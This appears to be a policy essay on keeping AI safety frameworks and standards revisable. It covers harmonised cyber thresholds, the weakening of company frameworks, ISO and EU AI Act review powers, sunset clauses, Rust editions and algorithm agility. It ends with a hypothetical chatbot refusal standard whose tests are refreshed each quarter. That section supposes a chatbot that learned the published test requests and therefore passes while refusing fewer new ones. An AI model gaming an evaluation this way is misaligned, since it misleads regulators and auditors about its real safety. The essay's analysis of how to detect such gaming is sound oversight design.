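If companies weaken their frameworks because they fear careless competitors, a shared minimum might help. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried in July to work out what one would look like. They found thresholds that are hard to compare, as with cyberattacks:

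| Framework | What calls for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, April 2025, High | Removing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |

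Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm that would follow, while OpenAI's High threshold depends on what the model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues think the two thresholds describe roughly the same danger, so a common minimum is feasible at that level. The other frameworks have no equivalent to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

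Their method converts each threshold into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the average harm from a success. They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm AI adds. Then they adjust for how the company releases the model, since people can copy and modify a model with public weights, while a company can restrict access to one it runs itself.

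Suppose criminals attempt a type of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a publicly available model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. If the company restricts access to vetted customers and this cuts exposure to a fifth, the model adds $25 million. All companies could apply the same limit to the added harm, and an auditor could check each input.

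The example's result also depends heavily on its inputs. If the true success rate with AI is 4% instead of 3%, the added harm is $200 million, or 60% more. Anterola and colleagues state that their inputs are illustrative guesses and that the evidence is weakest on how much each form of release changes the risk. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year for the total harm from cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

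For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. For automated AI research, they dropped expected harm and proposed to measure how fast AI is progressing, establish the usual trend, and check whether a model breaks it. They argue that this covers the wording of all three companies. Anthropic's threshold, for instance, is a model that could compress two years of recent progress into one. The drawback is that a break in the trend becomes visible only after progress has sped up.

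The proposal also borrows the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion from California and New York law as a benchmark for acceptable harm. Anterola and colleagues admit that the quantities don't match, because the laws count property damage from a single incident, while the proposal's estimate covers a year of losses and defence spending. As with Anthropic's draft bill, figures chosen for reporting could end up being used to decide which models may be released.

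### Why company frameworks change so easily

The C committee took 22 years to mark `gets` as obsolescent after the first known advice against using it. By contrast, Anthropic's safety policy changed seven times in its first 32 months, and the company's promise to pause lasted 29 months. One early threshold covered models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic acknowledged that this threshold was a stopgap while it learned more about the threats. After 13 months, the company downgraded it to a trigger for further testing.

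A programming language committee must satisfy voting members and the owners of existing programs. Anthropic needs only the approval of its board, which consults a group of trustees, and no outsider's work breaks when the company changes its safety framework. Mistakes are therefore easy to correct, but the people a safeguard protects cannot object in time, because the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. COBOL's users had a public review before the committee could drop a feature they relied on. Karnofsky wanted frequent revisions that settle open questions. Anthropic has revised often, but it dropped the question of a cyber threshold and never defined most of its higher safety levels.

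For the promises in these frameworks, weakening is a greater danger than lock-in. The evidence comes mainly from two companies, and some revisions made the frameworks stricter. But the added rules mostly require a company to report and explain, while the largest cuts removed limits on what it may do.

California's penalty for breaking a published framework gives only partial protection, because Anthropic meets such legal duties through separate compliance documents. The state therefore probably still cannot enforce the promises Anthropic makes beyond what the law requires.

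### What stays when the promises go

The concepts in these frameworks have lasted better than the promises. Anthropic stopped defining future safeguards by safety level because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid, but it still uses the levels to describe its current safeguards. Capability thresholds remain central to its policy, although the company found them far more ambiguous than it had expected. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR comparison of twelve company policies, nine of which contained such thresholds. Risk categories vary more. The current frameworks of all three leading companies cover biological weapons and automated AI research, but OpenAI dropped persuasion and Anthropic dropped cyberattacks.

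The concepts have lasted partly because others built on them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk. According to GovAI, the company frameworks also served as a foundation for the laws of California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. A large developer that decided thresholds were the wrong tool would still have to write them to comply with the law.

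This is not yet lock-in, because nobody has a better tool ready for use. As a replacement, Pistillo suggests a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. ISO, IEC or a national body would write the list, and frameworks and laws would refer to it. A company could then no longer drop a category such as cyberattacks from the shared list on its own. It also could not correct a mistake, as Anthropic did with its self-copying threshold, without waiting for the standards body.

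## Which rules keep a standard open to revision?

Moving a safeguard from one company's framework into a shared standard makes it harder to drop and slower to correct. Standards bodies, legislatures and software projects have tried several ways to keep shared texts open to correction. These methods differ most in what happens when nobody acts, which matters because busy committees and divided legislatures often do nothing.

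### Reviews that leave the old text in force

ISO is about to replace its current procedure, under which a committee reviews each standard at least every five years. According to the OECD's *ISO Systematic Review*, if the committee hasn't acted by the five-year mark, a ballot of all ISO members starts automatically. Members report whether their country uses the standard, whether it has adopted the standard nationally or in regulations, and whether the text is technically sound. The committee then confirms, revises or withdraws the standard.

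Periodic review ensures that somebody asks whether a standard needs revising, but it does little to encourage a critical answer. Confirming a standard takes no further work, while revising it starts a new project that needs a leader, experts and several years. CEN's *Review of European Standards* explains that CEN does not review European standards identical to ISO ones. If ISO confirms its version, the European copy counts as confirmed too.

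The stability dates that replace this system in 2027 give committees more responsibility. Each January, national bodies will receive a list of the standards whose dates fall that year, and the committee must decide on each standard before its date. The ISO/IEC rules set no consequence for missing the date, except that a Publicly Available Specification, the six-year stopgap, is automatically withdrawn.

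ISO and IEC have quicker procedures for small problems, but these cannot update a requirement. A correction may fix an error but may not update outdated information. A clarification must be issued within four weeks of an accepted request, and it may not change the standard's requirements.

A committee that expects frequent changes can hand part of its standard to a maintenance agency. ISO 4217, the standard for three-letter currency codes such as USD, works this way. When Croatia adopted the euro in January 2023, the agency retired the code for the kuna, and the committee did not have to write a new edition. This arrangement suits lists that people have little reason to dispute. A list of AI tests would be more contentious, but keeping it separate from the stable text could still help.

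Regulators can also fail to carry out required reviews for decades, as happened with the US limit on lead in air. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. The EPA set the lead limit in 1978 and first changed it in 2008, when it made the limit ten times stricter. By then researchers had linked much lower exposures to lost IQ in children. The EPA acted after an environmental group in Missouri sued and a federal judge set a deadline. The delay did less harm than it might have, because the phase-out of leaded petrol had already cut lead levels in most places. The Act let members of the public sue to enforce the review, which ISO's procedure does not.

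Even a punctual review may change nothing, as when NIST and its predecessor renewed DES three times.

### Powers to update AI rules

The EU can change its compute threshold without passing a new law. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved. The Commission does this by delegated act, a legal text it adopts under powers granted by a law. The delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

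Article 51 of the EU AI Act already separates the capabilities it targets from the way they are measured. A model falls under the stricter rules if it has "high impact capabilities", and training it with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it has them. The Commission may add benchmarks and other indicators, so classification could come to rely less on computation.

Work on revising the EU's compute threshold for "systemic" AI models has moved slowly. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans to update the threshold (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption.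 In October the Commission's research centre published six reports on how to regulate these models, which covered the compute threshold among other subjects, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Commission listed the review of the threshold among its priorities for the year and put the criteria for identifying systemic risk on a second list, of items to set aside. The Commission therefore put the old number ahead of work that might have reduced its importance. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that two months later the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The rules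 became enforceable in August, and no amendment had been reported by early December.

This delay is informative because most of the usual obstacles were missing. The Commission needed no consensus among national standards bodies, and the governments known to be pressing for a change wanted to relax the rule, which is normally easier than tightening it. One reason for the delay may be that companies can already contest a model's classification. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let them do so using evidence of the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Like the sharing of internet addresses, this workaround reduces the pressure to replace the original choice. Companies also value a number that doesn't change, and Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of how adaptability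 fits with legal predictability.

The Commission's other main power is to write common specifications, detailed rules that can stand in for harmonised standards. Article 41 of the EU AI Act allows this only if the Commission has asked the European standards bodies for a standard and they have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal or expected there within a reasonable period.

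The Commission has not yet used its power to adopt common specifications for AI. CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines for the high-risk standards, but they have promised to finish by the end of 2026, so it is difficult to argue that no standards are on the way. The power is not available for general-purpose models because the Commission had not requested a standard for them by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The Commission has used a similar power in medical-device law, for example in 2022, when it set performance requirements for certain high-risk blood tests. Lawmakers are also considering common specifications for other products in a *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would amend seven existing regulations, including those on batteries and protective equipment.

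The Commission must repeal a common specification once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject in the Official Journal. But the specification has no expiry date, so this stopgap would stay in force for as long as the committee failed to produce a standard.

The AI Act also requires the Commission to review the list of banned AI practices every year. In 2026 the European Union added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force. The preamble refers to the review duty, but that duty probably only partly explains the change. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not contain the ban. Parliament and the Council added it to a bill that they were already rushing through in order to postpone the high-risk rules.

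California's arrangement is weaker than the EU's because the Department of Technology can only advise on SB 53's definitions each year, and changing them takes a new law. The first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether legislators will act on it.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or sunset clause, puts the burden of finding votes on people who want to keep a rule rather than on those who want to end it. Many American states tried this after Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, which closed state agencies unless legislators renewed them. Richard Kearney found in *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) that 36 states had adopted such laws and about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a great deal of legislators' time and drew close attention from lobbyists for the agencies and the professions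 they regulated.

The effect of an expiry date depends on who cares about renewal. The United States introduced a temporary tax credit for research spending in 1981. Companies that benefited lobbied at each deadline, and Congress extended it sixteen times before making it permanent in 2015. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiry dates in tax law encourage this kind of lobbying by giving interest groups and politicians a reason to bargain again every few years.

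The defenders of safety rules are often less determined. From 2007 the US government required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists, under a programme that Congress had to renew periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Senate leaders tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. The programme lapsed on 28 July. Inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 sites, and the plants could no longer have staff checked against the government's list of suspected terrorists. Two years later Congress had not revived the programme.

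Expiry dates also give leverage to people who don't object to the rule itself. Texas reviews most state agencies about every twelve years. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to renew the board that licenses doctors because he wanted concessions on property tax and on which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to save the board.

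Expiry dates have worked better where new evidence arrived before the deadline. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave investigators new powers and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006, which suggests that the deadline alone prompted little reconsideration. But it extended only temporarily the power that the NSA used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the collection in 2013. The power lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that restored a narrower version and ended bulk collection. Without the deadline, the power would have stayed in force unless opponents had won a majority to change it.

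Some laws combine an expiry date with automatic renewal. The Commission's power to amend the compute threshold lasts five years, then renews for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) sets the same five-year term for a new power over machinery. The Commission has to report on its use of the power before the term ends, which gives lawmakers a chance to reconsider it, but the power continues if they do nothing.

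### Old and new versions side by side

The programming language Rust avoids much of the conflict that held up COBOL and C++. Its developers promised in 2015 that code which worked would keep working. Three years later they wanted to make `async` a reserved word, which would have broken any program that used it as a name. They put the change into a new edition, a named set of rules that each package (a separately published piece of code) chooses for itself:

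```toml
[package]
name = "payroll"
edition = "2018"
```

The Rust compiler reads each package by the rules of its own edition, then translates them all into the same internal form. A package written for the 2015 edition that has a function called `async` can therefore be part of the same program as one written for the 2018 edition, in which `async` is a reserved word. The newer package calls the old function by writing `r#async`. A tool automatically makes most of the changes needed to move a package to a newer edition. Further editions followed in 2021 and 2024.

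Python had no such arrangement, and its transition was much harder. Version 3, released in December 2008, changed how the language handles text, and a program could not mix modules from versions 2 and 3. Programmers could not move to version 3 until all the libraries they depended on had moved. Python's developers had planned to end support for version 2 in 2015, but in 2014 they postponed this to 2020.

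All Rust packages share one standard library, so an edition cannot remove a dangerous function from it. The function `mem::uninitialized`, which lets a program use memory before putting anything valid there, has been deprecated since 2019 but remains available. A package that names no edition gets the 2015 rules, so a programmer who does nothing stays on the oldest version. The compiler's maintainers also have to support every edition, much as C compilers still support old versions of C. Vittorio Romeo proposed a similar scheme for C++, called epochs, around the time of the Prague meeting in 2020. The committee did not adopt it, partly because C++ templates mix code from different files, which makes it unclear whose rules should apply.

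Rust can allow old versions to remain in use because an old package mostly affects its users. An AI developer that stayed on a 2027 safety test could put everyone else at risk, so a safety standard would need a date after which the old version is no longer valid.

The law can also hold back a newer version of a standard. When a US federal agency cites a private standard, only the edition approved by the Office of the Federal Register has legal force. This stops private committees from changing the law by revising their standards.

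### Swappable algorithms

Internet protocols carry the idea further by letting designers replace one component and keep the rest. When a browser connects to a website, it lists the encryption algorithms it supports and the site picks one. In RFC 7696, a set of guidelines written for the IETF in 2015, Russ Housley tells designers to label every algorithm so that both sides know which is in use. He also recommends listing the compulsory algorithms in a separate companion document, so that the IETF can replace one without reopening the protocol. Some companion documents mark an algorithm "MUST-" to warn that it is compulsory now but probably will not be for long.

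Housley acknowledged that retiring an algorithm remains very hard, and that weak algorithms last far too long because people dislike breaking connections even for the sake of security. In 2015 researchers described FREAK, an attack that exploited this problem. In the 1990s US export rules had required software sold abroad to use deliberately weak keys. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many servers still accepted the weak keys 15 years later. An attacker who controlled part of the network could trick a browser and a server into using a weak key without either noticing, even though both supported strong encryption. The attacker could then break the key in a few hours for about $100 of rented computing.

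Some designers therefore offer no choice of algorithms. WireGuard, a program for secure connections, supports a single set, and if one algorithm fails, all users must update. That prevents this type of attack but makes the switch to new algorithms abrupt.

A replaceable part can also stop being replaceable if nobody replaces it. When engineers tested version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects websites, some network equipment dropped the connections because it had only handled older version numbers. The designers had to make the new version look like the old one. Google's David Benjamin then devised GREASE, which has browsers regularly include meaningless values in their lists of supported options. Equipment that cannot handle unfamiliar values then fails at once, while its makers are still paying attention. An AI standard could similarly change part of each test every year, whether or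 not the old part had failed, so that companies and auditors never build procedures that assume the tests won't change.

### What each default invites

| If nobody acts | Devices | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The old rule stays | ISO reviews, the EU's compute threshold, SB 53's yearly advice | Ask for more study, postpone the review, or confirm the text again |
| The old rule ends | ISO's six-year stopgaps, ANSI's ten-year limit, sunset clauses | Block renewal, or demand something in return for it |
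| The old rule stays until its successor arrives | Common specifications | Delay the successor |
| Old and new both work | Rust editions, swappable algorithms | Keep choosing the weaker one, or force others back to it |

Every default favours one side, so the best choice depends on which side is better organised. With safety rules, the companies that would pay for them are usually better organised, as the owners of old programs were in the COBOL dispute. This makes an expiry date risky for a safeguard that has real force, as the chemical plant case showed. But under a plain review clause, the same companies can block an improvement by prolonging the review.

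In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described "penalty defaults" in contract law, rules that apply when a contract doesn't address an issue and that the better-informed party would rather avoid. This gives that party a reason to negotiate a better term. A safety standard could similarly give the companies with the most influence over its next version a reason to revise it, by making inaction inconvenient for them.

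### An evaluation standard built to change

Suppose a standards body writes a standard for public chatbots, with a main text and an annex. The main text states the aim that a chatbot must not give the public usable help in breaking into a computer system but must still answer ordinary security questions. Only the full committee can change the main text. The annex contains the test. Version 1 has 1,000 harmful requests, of which the chatbot must refuse 98%, and a set of legitimate questions that it must answer.

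The annex takes effect on 1 January 2028, and a pass on version 1 is sufficient evidence until 31 December 2029. A named office in a government AI institute is responsible for the annex. The office has a budget and must publish version 2 by the end of June 2029, which leaves companies six months to change over.

Every three months, the office writes 200 new requests of the same kinds and gives them to each chatbot that has passed the test. If a chatbot fails 10 or more, the office replaces the test early. A chatbot whose true refusal rate is 98% would fail about 4 of the 200 and would have less than a 1% chance of failing 10 or more. One that had learned the published requests and refused only 90% of new ones would have more than a 99% chance of failing that many.

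The standard requires two alarms in one quarter, from different developers, to trigger a replacement, because a single alarm may be false. If the office checks ten chatbots every quarter for a year, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one sound chatbot sets off the alarm, but only about a 1% chance that two do so in the same quarter. Outside researchers can also trigger a replacement by showing that a chatbot that passed the test still gives usable help, once the office has reproduced their result. After either trigger, the office has 120 days to publish a new version.

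Protection has to continue while a new version of a standard replaces the old one. Suppose two chatbots fail 14 and 17 of the new requests in September 2028, and the office publishes version 2 in January 2029. Until the end of June, every chatbot must still pass version 1, and developers also run version 2 and report the results. From July only version 2 applies, even to chatbots already on the market, which could have stayed on the old rules under the AI Act's exemption for existing high-risk systems. The EU's interim arrangement for machinery makers is a weaker transition rule of this kind, and one reason given for it in the 2026 regulation is the need to avoid a legal gap.

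If the office misses its deadline and there is no version 2 at the end of 2029, version 1 remains compulsory, but each new chatbot also needs an individual assessment by the institute, which takes longer. Developers that might have preferred to keep an easy test then have a reason to want a new one and to support the budget of the office that writes it.

The office could still weaken the standard by choosing gentler requests. To catch this, it would run each new version on a fixed set of older models before publishing it and report which results changed. If a model that failed version 1 passed version 2, the full committee would have to approve the new version. This would make the standard easier to tighten than to loosen, so mistakes that made it too strict would take longer to fix.

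The aim and the test are also hard to separate cleanly. Goodman (2023), in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, argues that the EU's practice of leaving technical details to standards worked for products such as toys but is harder for AI, because many of the details involve disputes over values. One such dispute is whether explaining a well-known software flaw to a student counts as "usable help", and whoever writes the requests settles it. Goodman doubts that standards bodies will answer such questions, and suggests working them out in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. In this example, the committee could list the disputed cases in the main text after public comment and let the office change only the wording and the technical details.

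The arrangement depends most on the office having staff. If a government cut the office's budget, companies would wait a long time for their individual assessments. They might then press lawmakers to abolish the requirement rather than fund the office, and lawmakers could act quickly, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk rules.
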